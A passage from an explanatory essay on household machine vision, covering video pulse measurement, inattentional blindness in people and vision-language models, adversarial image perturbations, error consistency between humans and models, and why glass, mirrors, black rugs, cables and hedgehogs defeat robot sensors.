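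When a person sits still in good light, published methods for measuring heart rate from video usually come within a few beats per minute of a sensor on the finger or chest. Movement makes them less accurate because turning the head changes the light on the cheek far more than blood does. Exercise is worse, since someone taking two steps per second moves at 120 steps per minute, which is also a plausible heart rate. Newer methods compare the colour channels, because a change in lighting tends to affect red, green and blue alike, while a pulse affects green most. Heavy video compression, which is common in home cameras, can remove the pulse signal completely.

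Darker skin contains more melanin, which absorbs some of the light on its way to and from the blood. In 2020, Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan pooled three datasets with 73 people and more than 400 videos. Methods for measuring heart rate from video worked on all skin types under some conditions, but on average they did significantly worse on the darkest skin. An average error over a mostly light-skinned test group would hide this difference.

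### Seeing in the dark

The human eye responds to wavelengths up to about 700 nanometres. The silicon in an ordinary camera chip responds up to roughly 1,000, so it also detects near-infrared light. By day, a filter usually blocks this light because it would distort the colours. After dark, a typical security camera moves the filter aside and switches on its infrared lamp to take its grey night picture.

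The camera's near-infrared lamp has a limited range, and the picture loses colour, so a description of an intruder's jacket based on it may be wrong. Glass in front of the camera can reflect the lamp and hide whatever is behind it. Measuring a pulse with the camera is also harder at night, because haemoglobin absorbs near-infrared much more weakly than green light.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths much longer than those of visible light. They need no lamp and can show a warm body against a cool wall in complete darkness. But ordinary window glass blocks these wavelengths, so a thermal camera in the kitchen would not detect someone standing outside a glass garden door. Passive infrared sensors also respond to heat but produce no picture.

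### When people look but don't notice

Simons and Chabris (1999) told volunteers to count the passes in a film of people playing with basketballs. Someone in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. According to *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), roughly half the viewers did not notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

Even experts miss things they aren't looking for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which Drew and colleagues put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into chest scans. Of the radiologists who searched these scans for lung nodules, 83 per cent failed to report the gorilla, and many of them had looked straight at it. In a more realistic case, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists who were asked to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye.

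People also miss changes. In 1997, Rensink and colleagues showed volunteers two alternating versions of a photograph, separated by a brief blank, and many took a surprisingly long time to find the difference. A sudden change normally attracts the eye because it looks like movement, but the blank hides that signal. Leaving the room hides it too, so somebody who steps out of the kitchen for a minute may well not notice on returning that a cable now runs across a different part of the floor.

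People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments suggest that this is mostly because people become more willing to answer "no" after a long run of empty pictures, which is similar to raising a detector's confidence threshold.

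An object detector with a fixed threshold applies the same calculation to the millionth frame as to the first. A simple program can find a moved cable by subtracting one picture from another, though it will also pick up every shadow that has shifted. Consistency doesn't help a detector with things it cannot recognise at all, such as some of the small fires in Sandireddy's images.

### Do models have similar lapses?

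Vision-language models are less consistent than simple detectors, partly because their output depends on what they are asked. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on 12 medical images and gave the images to four models. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial, the models reported the star in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. When asked to count the pairs of ribs, GPT-4o never mentioned the star and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54 per cent of the time.

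This resembles the gorilla experiment, except that viewers who missed the gorilla said so when the researchers asked them afterwards. A model that counts the ribs but doesn't mention the star may have detected it and treated it as irrelevant, and Shin claims only that the models failed to report it. The open instruction was also practically an invitation to look for the star. The test was small, two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays, and GPT-4o was already two years old.

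If a model detects a danger but doesn't mention it, the result is as bad for someone relying on the answer as if the model had missed it. In Shin's written radiology cases, when asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, dangerous finding in only 8 per cent of cases, and Sonnet in 48 per cent. With an open request, both mentioned it nearly every time. The gap varied widely across the study's seven models, and one flagship model usually reported the danger even when the request was narrow. In a trial of 24 scenarios, a second, open-ended check recovered every omitted finding. At home, someone who asks whether the iron is off should probably also ask whether anything else in the picture looks dangerous.

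GPT-5.5 failed to find differences between two panels, and models can also miss differences between ordinary photographs. In an example from *ReactBench* (2026), a billboard behind a tennis net is missing from the second of two pictures, but the model reports no difference. Expectation also seems to mislead models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) describes tests of ten models on 118 pictures from which people had removed an essential part of an object. The models often reported that the missing part was visible.

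### What this means at home

The most obvious use is night watching, since a camera with an infrared lamp can cover a hallway for eight hours, which few people would do well. But when real events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. At one image per minute, eight hours give 480 images, and the 0.7 per cent false-alarm rate of one of Sandireddy's fire detectors would mean about three false alarms a night. In practice the alarms would probably cluster, because pictures of the same hallway are alike, and one lamp that the detector mistakes for fire could set it off every night. Like people who monitor robots, an owner who checks these alerts is looking for a rare real event among many harmless ones, the situation in which Wolfe's volunteers missed most.

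An owner can check some detections, such as a person in the garden, by looking at the clip. But the owner can't confirm a pulse reading of 110 from a clip of someone's face, and has to take the pulse by hand or use a proper monitor. A system that used subtle cues to judge someone's health would be even harder to check. It might work well for one member of the household and badly for another with darker skin, and the owner couldn't tell this from the picture. It is sensible to treat such a result as a reason to take a measurement, and to rely on that measurement instead.

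A visitor who sees a camera in a living room will probably assume that it records roughly what another guest would notice, such as who came, what they wore and what they did, and is unlikely to think of heart rate or breathing. Household cameras don't photograph retinas or take X-rays, and video compression may destroy the pulse signal, so they reveal much less about visitors today than the medical results might suggest. But stored footage can outlast the software people had in mind when they agreed to be recorded, and later models may extract more from it.

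Reducing picture quality does not reliably protect privacy. Gichoya and colleagues' models could still predict race better than chance from X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Living-room video differs from X-rays, but nobody can confirm by eye that a blurred recording has lost all its sensitive information. Deleting the footage, or not recording it, is more reliable.

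## Why do people and machines make different mistakes?

The models that could tell a man's retina from a woman's relied on cues that no doctor had pointed out to them. This is normal for learned systems, because training rewards a network for right answers, whatever it bases them on. A network can come to depend on parts of a picture that people ignore or can't see. It then makes mistakes where those cues are misleading, so its mistakes differ from people's.

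### Any cue that predicts the label

Photographs of cats and dogs on the web differ in their backgrounds as well as in the animals' ears and muzzles. When Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose photographs for an experiment with volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they left out pictures with large green lawns or fields, because almost all of these showed dogs and they didn't want people to answer by colour. A network trained to tell cats from dogs on unfiltered photographs can use that hint, and nothing in ordinary training discourages it from doing so. It could do very well on test photographs from the same source and still label a cat on a lawn as a dog.

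In shortcut learning, a network learns a cue that predicts the label in the training images but fails elsewhere. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) describes an extreme case in which other researchers added a single pixel to small photographs to indicate each one's category. The networks relied on that pixel and ignored the rest of the picture.

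People take shortcuts too, such as using a lawn as a clue that an animal is a dog. But a person who has lived with a dog also knows what it looks like on a sofa, in the bath and from behind. A network learns only from its training images, so its shortcuts may go unnoticed until it sees different kinds of images (a distribution shift), for example when it moves from tidy show homes to a real one.

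### Texture where people use shape

A normal photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a network used. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People call the image a cat, but typical networks of the time called it an elephant.

Shape bias measures how often a viewer identifies a picture by its shape rather than its texture. The standard test, described in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), has 1,200 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another. Researchers keep only the pictures for which the viewer named one of those two categories, and shape bias is the share of these on which the viewer went by shape. If a network goes by shape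 on 540 pictures, by texture on 360, and names something else on the other 300, its shape bias is 540 ÷ 900 = 0.60.

People have a shape bias of about 0.96. OpenCLIP, an open model that learned from captioned web images, scores 0.60, and Google's much larger ViT-22B scores 0.87. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures, scores 0.99. A network can be accurate and still have a low shape bias. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of about 0.42 and 0.47 for two networks that classified 86 to 87 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly.

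All of these models are several years old, and Wolff's team didn't test the chat models that people now use to ask about pictures. The spread from 0.42 to 0.99 still shows that a preference for texture isn't built into neural networks in general. But the score ignores accuracy, so a model that classified 50 pictures by shape and gave nonsense answers for the other 1,150 would score a perfect 1.0.

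Networks probably tend to rely on texture because it is available everywhere in a picture. A small patch of fur can suggest an animal, while recognising an outline requires combining distant parts of the picture. In a home, a model that relies heavily on texture could misidentify a dog in a knitted jumper or a cushion with a fake-fur cover, though few people would have difficulty with either.

### Changes too small to notice

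Networks can also respond to patterns so faint that people overlook them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's answer. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, show a picture of a vase of flowers that a network labels correctly. After a program adds a faint pattern across the whole picture, the network confidently labels it a cat. Such a perturbation can work even if no pixel value changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

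To compute the pattern, a program starts with a trained network and a photograph. For each number in the picture, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's score for "cat". It then shifts all the numbers a little in whichever direction raises the score, without exceeding a fixed limit, and repeats this several times. Training uses much the same calculation but adjusts the network instead of the picture.

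Tiny changes to a picture can have a big effect because there are so many of them. A color picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose changing any one number by one level moves the "cat" score by 0.0001. If every number changes by two levels in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by less than 0.1. If all the changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by 196,608 × 2 × 0.0001, or about 39. A real network is more complicated than a sum, but this is roughly why random noise can have little effect on it while a computed pattern of the same strength makes it fail.

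A pattern computed to fool some networks often fools others as well. Elsayed and colleagues computed such patterns using one group of networks, and the patterns fooled two networks outside the group between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the images. When the team turned the same patterns upside down before adding them to the images, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the answers changed.

A camera is very unlikely to produce an adversarial perturbation by chance, and an attacker has little reason to compute one to fool a robot vacuum. For a household, these perturbations matter mainly as evidence about what networks respond to, and researchers disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

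### Faults, or information that people can't use?

Researchers used to treat adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to make a model mislabel them, mostly as accidents of training or of working with so many numbers at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that do predict the label. They call a feature useful if it tends to go with the right label, meaning that y × f(x) is positive on average, where f(x) is the strength of the feature in picture x and y is +1 or −1 depending on the label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each picture, within a permitted limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A feature that is useful but not robust helps a model label ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with changes that nobody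 notices.

In one experiment, researchers built a training set that looks mislabeled to people. They gave each photograph a new label at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network answer "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unmodified, correctly labeled photographs with good accuracy. It can't have learned this from the visible animals, because the labels were assigned without regard to them. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help identify real cats.

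A second experiment took the opposite approach, using training pictures that preserved mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way also resisted attacks fairly well. When the features came from an ordinary network instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. So at least part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

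The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these features are useful for prediction. It suggests that our eyesight may not be sharp enough to recognise them, or that we may be unable to take in patterns that extend across a whole image. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason, because networks also fail when somebody changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and people see these changes well. Here the network relies on something that people can see but disregard.

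The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues is probably incomplete. They note that another researcher constructed perturbations that fool a network without exploiting any useful features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus and propose a different cause. A network can represent more features than it has internal units by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on normal images, because only a few features are active at a time. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, and their overlaps can add up to a strong false signal for one of them.

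Gorton and Lewis tested this on very small networks that had to pack 100 features into 20 units. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the packing. Their evidence from a real image network is weaker, because nobody can yet directly adjust superposition in such a network. They could only show that more resistant networks scored better on an indirect measure of superposition.

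Both explanations could be partly right. Gorton and Lewis explain the oddly labelled training set by saying that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. Under either explanation, a network made to ignore such patterns must give up predictive information or represent fewer features. That may be one reason manufacturers can't simply fix the problem in the next software update.

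### Do the same patterns affect people?

If the faint patterns contain real information, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks to compute perturbations, adding a layer that blurred the pictures roughly as the eye does. They allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which people could notice but which didn't change what an unhurried viewer recognized in the picture. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering black-and-white patterns, and 38 volunteers had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

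A person might do worse because the picture is noisier, so the team also showed pictures with the perturbation upside down. This adds the same amount of noise, but the pattern no longer fits the picture. Most people were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than upside down: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance, which noise alone can't explain.

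Veerabadran and colleagues report that error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with the upside-down control. This appears to be the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match group by group. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence on this point. Their other experiments were new and had no time limit. Participants saw two versions of a photograph side by side, such as a photograph of an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

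The most convincing of these experiments used two versions of a picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who simply preferred the sharper picture would give the same answer to both questions, but the participants' answers changed with the question. They chose the version that the networks would have chosen in 55 to 57 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

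With changes of at most two levels, people followed the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations followed it on 85.3 per cent. If we assume that each answer was either decided by the perturbation or a random choice between two equally likely options, the perturbation decided about 4 per cent of people's answers and 71 per cent of the network's. According to Elsayed and Mozer, the participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily.

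Dujmović and colleagues question a much stronger claim, made by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. That study showed people images that look like abstract shapes or television static but that networks label with great confidence. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović's team point out that matching the network on two images out of 48 was enough to count as agreement. By this method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would also have agreed with the network. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10 per cent of the images, where guessing would give 2 per cent. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of that experiment matched the network on even half the images.

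The team then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, 200 people labelled ten such images, with four answers to choose from. When the wrong answers were random, people picked the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong answers also fitted the picture, this fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, the network called an image containing a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the other plausible answers included a table lamp, a lighter and a missile. The network had been more than 99 per cent confident with 1,000 labels to choose from. In another experiment, the team generated images that looked like static, and people did no better than chance on any of them. People also did no better with images chosen because they fooled at least nine networks out of ten.

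These results are compatible with Veerabadran's. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the effect Elsayed's team found is real but describe it as small. The two sides also used different pictures. One used photographs with a faint pattern added, which still resemble the natural images people have learned from, and the other used static, which doesn't. Most plausibly, people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks depend on but give them far less weight than networks do. If a pattern makes a network call a vase a cat, a person who looks at the picture for a few seconds will almost always still call it a vase.

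### When two viewers fail on the same pictures

A person and a model can each be right on 90 per cent of pictures and fail on quite different ones. Error consistency measures how far two viewers fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They agree on a picture, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. The measure is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

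If the two viewers' mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. If researchers also observe 82 per cent agreement, kappa is 0.

At a kappa of 0.5, the observed agreement is 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 91 per cent. The viewers disagree on the remaining 9 per cent. Because they are equally accurate, each fails alone on half of that, or 4.5 per cent. Each fails on 10 per cent in total, so both fail on 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 per cent.

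This makes a big difference when one viewer checks the other. Suppose the model labels 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong, and a person labels the same pictures independently:

| Kappa | Pictures on which both fail | Model errors that the person gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 of 100 |
| 0.28 | 3.5% | 65 of 100 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 of 100 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 of 100 |

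The model's accuracy and the person's are the same in every row, so an owner can't tell from a product's accuracy figure how much a second look would help.

Kappa doesn't record which wrong answers the viewers give, which also matters when a person checks a model's labels. If a model labels a charging cable "rope" and a person calls it a shoelace, both are wrong, but their disagreement gives somebody a reason to look again. If both call it a shadow, nobody will look again. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often two viewers choose the same wrong label when both are mistaken.

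### Blurring pictures and matching difficulty

The average kappas in the table of 0.43 between two people and 0.28 between OpenCLIP and a person come from Wolff and colleagues, who used a benchmark of distorted photographs that people had seen for a fifth of a second each. The team then blurred the pictures slightly before giving them to the model, without retraining it. Its kappa with a person rose to 0.37 and its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96. Its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent, which is also the average for people.

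Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the eye's optics and early visual processing, which remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blurred picture is therefore closer to what reached the volunteers' brains. The team had tuned the strength of the blur on the benchmark, which could have inflated the result, but a filter based on older measurements of human eyesight gave almost the same kappa, 0.365.

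Their result also weakens the theory, suspected by some researchers, that learning to generate pictures makes a model's mistakes more human-like. The theory was based on Imagen, whose kappa of 0.31 had been the highest until then. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, and when Wolff's team shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP in the same way, OpenCLIP's kappa rose to 0.35. All this applies to very short glances. Someone who can study a picture for several seconds receives more detail, moves their eyes and probably makes different mistakes.

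Making a home robot more human-like in this way could make thin objects harder for it to see. The blur that worked best would leave a cable one pixel thick with only about a sixth of its contrast. Accuracy also limits how closely any model's mistakes can match people's. On this benchmark, the highest kappa that any model could reach with people is 0.674, and it would have to be wrong on a third of the pictures to reach it. As a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its kappa approaches zero, because it makes hardly any mistakes that people could share. Wolff and colleagues expect a model that becomes more accurate than people to rely on features that people don't use, and so to make different mistakes.

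Averaging over many distortions can hide where models and people differ, because a given amount of blur may be much harder for people than a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the benchmark's conditions by how much each one reduced people's accuracy, into four groups: nearly normal, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. They left the last group out of their model rankings because the errors of viewers who are guessing have no meaningful pattern to compare.

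Xu and colleagues tested 31 models of three types. Convolutional networks scan the image with small local filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and combine information from all of them. The third type, which the researchers call vision-language models, learned from images together with text. Most of these only score how well a picture fits a phrase, so they are simpler than models that answer questions in a chat.

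Which models made the most human-like errors depended on how hard the pictures were. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard pictures, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and for heavy blur and noise the kappa between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Models that had also learned from text ranked well at both levels of difficulty, which may be due more to their much larger collections of training images than to their design. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. A model that fails like a person in good light may therefore fail quite differently at dusk, so an owner's daytime experience may not carry over.

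### Are human-like errors desirable?

Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable, and that people will find its failures more acceptable. This makes sense for a robot that works alone. If it overlooks the same things as its owner, the owner can guess what will cause trouble, such as a dark cable on a dark floor in the evening, and clear it away beforehand.

The same similarity is a disadvantage when a person reviews what a system reports. A reviewer who sees the warm wall lamp that Sandireddy's detector took for a fire will reject the alarm at once, but may miss the dark cable just as the system did. A rough estimate from Wolff's averages is that OpenCLIP and a person would both fail on about 11 per cent of the benchmark's pictures. Blurring the pictures for the model raises this to about 15 per cent, and for two people it is about 17 per cent. If the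 only aim is to minimise the errors that both viewers miss, the less human-like model, without blurring, is the better choice.

Because people and machines make different mistakes, a person can catch some of a machine's errors, but only when they can judge the answer themselves. They can't check a pulse reading by eye, for example. When the person and the machine disagree, someone also has to take the time to decide which is right.

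For most household uses, it seems better for a machine's mistakes to differ from people's, as long as the owner can find out what they are. An owner can learn from experience that a robot vacuum jams on tassels, even if no person would have trouble with them, and the manufacturer could mention it in the manual. If the owner and the vacuum both overlook a dark cable, the owner may not find out until the vacuum has pulled a lamp off the table.

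## Which household objects and surfaces defeat a robot's sensors?

A robot vacuum can run over a dark cable because its software fails to recognise it or because its sensors barely detect it. Better training does little to fix the second problem. Cameras and depth sensors work best on solid, matt, fairly pale objects with some pattern, but many things in homes are clear, shiny, black, plain, thin or soft.

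### Glass

A painted wall scatters laser light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor whatever the angle of the beam. Clean glass scatters hardly any. About nine tenths of the light passes through, and most of the rest reflects as it would from a mirror, so it returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the pane almost head-on.

*Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (2023) describes two typical errors that follow from this. The sensor may measure whatever is behind the glass, or return no measurement. Suppose a robot is one metre from the glass door in the example kitchen, and a garden wall stands four metres beyond the door. The sensor may report five metres of clear space. If it returns nothing and the software treats blanks as free space, the robot may hit the door. Treating blanks as obstacles will make the robot stop in front of many harmless things.

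Smaller glass objects cause similar trouble. *S2P3* (2023) shows a commercial depth sensor, the RealSense L515, making errors on common household objects. Strong reflections made surfaces seem too far away, and a semi-transparent vase partly disappeared. A robot hand relying on these measurements could knock the vase over while reaching past it.

A robot with two cameras can still miss a clean pane of glass, because the pane has no pattern of its own for the cameras to match, and the reflections on it shift as the robot moves. People walk into glass doors too, but they can usually spot the glass by its frame, handle or fingerprints.

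Light also has a property that neither eyes nor ordinary cameras measure to any useful extent. It oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel, and reflection from glass favours some directions of oscillation over others, which makes the light partly polarised. A camera can measure this through filters set at different angles. *Polarimetric Information for Multi-Modal 6D Pose Estimation of Photometrically Challenging Objects* (2023) gives the brightness behind each filter as

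brightness = average × (1 + ρ × cos(2 × (φ − filter angle))),

where ρ is the degree of polarisation, from 0 to 1, and φ is its direction. Take a matt wall and a reflection in a pane, both with an average brightness of 100 and a φ of zero. If the wall has a ρ of 0.02, filters at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees give 102, 100, 98 and 100. If the reflection has a ρ of 0.5, they give 150, 100, 50 and 100. An ordinary camera would record the same brightness for both.

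Rajyaguru, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PolarDepth*, use a single polarisation camera to produce both an ordinary colour picture and one that encodes polarisation. Their software estimates depth from each and combines the estimates pixel by pixel, giving more weight to colour for matt surfaces and to polarisation for reflective ones. In glass-walled corridors, they report better depth estimates than from colour alone, and better tracking of the camera's own movement. The experiments do not show that the method prevents collisions, as the technology site Xataka points out. Average depth errors could fall considerably while a few panes remained undetected, so testing this would require sending a robot towards many panes and counting the collisions.

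Polarisation sensing also has physical limits. Ogihara, Higuchi and colleagues note in *Mapping in Indoor Environments Including Transparent Objects* that light reflected from a transparent object and light passing through it partly cancel each other's polarisation. Light that bounces straight back from a pane is not polarised. The signal is therefore weakest directly ahead of a robot driving straight at a glass door, though parts of the pane further to the side may still reveal the door.

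Lasers can also help to find glass if the software uses the strength of the returning light as well as the distance. In a 2017 study described by Xataka, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney tested this with a PR2 robot in two office buildings and identified about 95 per cent of the glass panels, with no false positives. That is a good result for a sensor that many vacuums already carry in some form. In a home, though, the same robot passes the same few doors every day, so it might miss the same pane repeatedly.

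### Mirrors

A mirror reflects nearly all of a laser beam in a new direction. If a robot is two metres from a mirrored wardrobe, its beam might bounce off the mirror and hit a chair 1.5 metres further along the path. The sensor would measure 3.5 metres, and the software would place a chair 1.5 metres behind the wardrobe door. After a full scan, the map may contain part of a second bedroom that doesn't exist.

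Checking the laser against the cameras would not reveal the error, because two cameras can match the reflected chair as well as a real one and will also measure 3.5 metres. A good mirror gives different sensors consistent readings of a room that isn't there, whereas glass often gives them conflicting readings. The robot may also detect its own reflection as another robot coming towards it at the same speed. A robot vacuum has this problem only with mirrors that reach nearly to the floor, but a humanoid could have it with a mirror in the hall.

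### Black rugs and white walls

The downward-facing sensor that keeps a robot vacuum from falling down the stairs typically shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much returns. In a simple design, the vacuum treats too little returning light as a sign of a drop. Suppose pale wood reflects half of the infrared light and a black rug reflects a twentieth. The rug returns only a tenth as much light as the wood, so the vacuum may stop at the rug's edge as if it had reached a staircase.

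Manufacturers have good reason to accept this false alarm, because a missed drop would send the machine down the stairs. Some owners tape over the sensors so that the vacuum will clean the rug, but this also removes the protection at the stairs. Owners can't easily predict which rugs will cause trouble, because many dyes that look black to people reflect near-infrared light quite well. A vacuum may therefore cross one black rug and refuse another that looks the same.

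Plain white walls are a problem for robots that measure distance with two cameras. These robots calculate how far away a point is from how much it shifts between the two pictures. If the cameras are six centimetres apart and each has a picture 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree view, the focal length is 320 pixels, and a point on a wall 1.5 metres away shifts by 320 × 0.06 ÷ 1.5 = 12.8 pixels. On a plain wall, every patch looks like the one next to it, so the software can't tell which points match.

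Surfaces with regular patterns can be worse than blank ones, because they may produce a wrong answer instead of none. If wallpaper has stripes that repeat every five pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. If the mismatch gives a shift of 7.8 pixels, the software would place the wall 2.5 metres away, a metre further than it is. On a large bare wall, the middle is the difficult part because it is far from anything unique to match, such as the edge of a door or a picture. A plain white table can cause the same problem when a robot tries to put a glass on it.

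### Cables, socks and other things on the floor

Thin objects may cover too few pixels to be detected. In a picture 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a cable four millimetres thick and 1.5 metres away appears about 0.85 pixels wide.

The cable may still show up in the image. Suppose the floor has a brightness of 150 and the cable 30. If the cable falls entirely within one row of pixels, their brightness drops to 48, which is easy to detect. If it straddles two rows equally, both drop only to 99. A pale grey cable with a brightness of 130 would lower two rows from 150 to about 142, and a faint shadow or a seam in the floor could cause the same drop.

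The same cable appears about nine arcminutes thick to a person (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and someone with normal sight can resolve roughly one arcminute. For the camera to capture one pixel per arcminute in the middle of the picture, its image would need to be nearly 6,900 pixels wide instead of 640. But twenty degrees away from where a person is looking, vision is about a tenth as sharp and the cable is close to the limit of what they can resolve. This is one reason people trip over cables they could easily have seen by looking straight at them.

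A robot can compensate by getting closer. At half a metre, the cable is 2.6 pixels thick in the image, and a vacuum moving at 30 centimetres per second still has more than 1.5 seconds to react.

Depth sensors also have trouble with thin objects. When the pair of cameras described above looks down at the floor from 1.5 metres, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the measured distance by about three centimetres. That is seven times the thickness of the cable, so the cable can't be distinguished from noise. The sensor in *S2P3* also lost measurements along the boundaries of objects, and a cable is so thin that nearly all of it lies close to a boundary.

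A good sensor can miss low objects because of where it points. Many robot vacuums have a spinning laser in a small turret on top, which scans a flat slice of the room eight to ten centimetres above the floor. It detects chair legs and walls very well, but the beam passes over cables, socks and most pet waste. The bumper does not help much either, because an object has to resist the robot to trigger it.

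### Robot vacuums on an obstacle course

Several review sites test robot vacuums on courses of household clutter. One of them, RTINGS, puts shoes, socks, a USB cord, an extension cord, a pet bowl and two piles of fake pet waste in the same places for every model (*Our Robot Vacuum Tests*). Its testers count how often the vacuum avoids an object, touches it, or gets so stuck that someone has to free it (*Test Bench 1.0*). They run the course three times because avoidance is inconsistent.

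According to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*, seven models avoided none of the six obstacles in tests by the technology site CNET. One of them was the 3i S10 Ultra, whose marketing promises "perfect obstacle avoidance". The best model tested, the SwitchBot S20, avoided five obstacles but had a critical failure with simulated pet waste.

Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* describes a course with 24 objects and a more chaotic "torture test". The site buys the machines it tests but can earn a commission when readers buy through its links. In 2025, it scored vacuums on five tests, covering pet waste, toys, cloth, cords and a mixture of everything. Most models failed at least one, while the Roborock Saros 10R got a perfect score. Most models could fail at least one test even if they did fairly well on each. If all five tests were equally hard and their results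 independent, a model that passed each one 87 per cent of the time would have only an even chance of passing them all.

Sites also differ in what they count as a failure, so their scores are not comparable. A vacuum that nudges a shoe does no harm, but one that touches pet waste may spread it through the house, so knowing which obstacle the robot hit is more useful than a total such as five out of six.

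Three runs are also too few to establish that a robot is reliable. A model that hits pet waste one time in five would still avoid it in all three runs about half the time. Even a model that does well in a review can be a bad choice for a household where a dog has an accident once a month while the vacuum is due to run. If the vacuum avoids the mess nine times in ten, the chance of at least one collision over a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent.

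### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Hedgehogs are low, soft and fairly slow, and they tend to be out at night. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of robotic mower on hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres. They ran each mower towards a hedgehog 12 times from about three metres away, using animals of four sizes in three positions. All 216 tests took place in daylight on flat, well-trimmed lawns, which should have suited any camera.

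No mower turned away before touching a hedgehog, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. Mowers that detected a hedgehog did so by bumping into it. None detected the youngest animals, which weighed under 200 grams.

In 36 tests, a small hedgehog passed under the blades without visible injury, and the researchers left these out of their damage statistics. The other 180 tests ended as follows:

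| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Mower turned away without contact | 0 |
| Mower touched or tipped the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
| Mower drove onto the hedgehog without breaking the skin | 28 |
| Mower injured the hedgehog | 45 |

The injuries ranged from small punctures to partial decapitation. The Gardena Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten scored tests, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused eight in nine. The only model with a camera caused three in 11, which is too little evidence to judge cameras in general.

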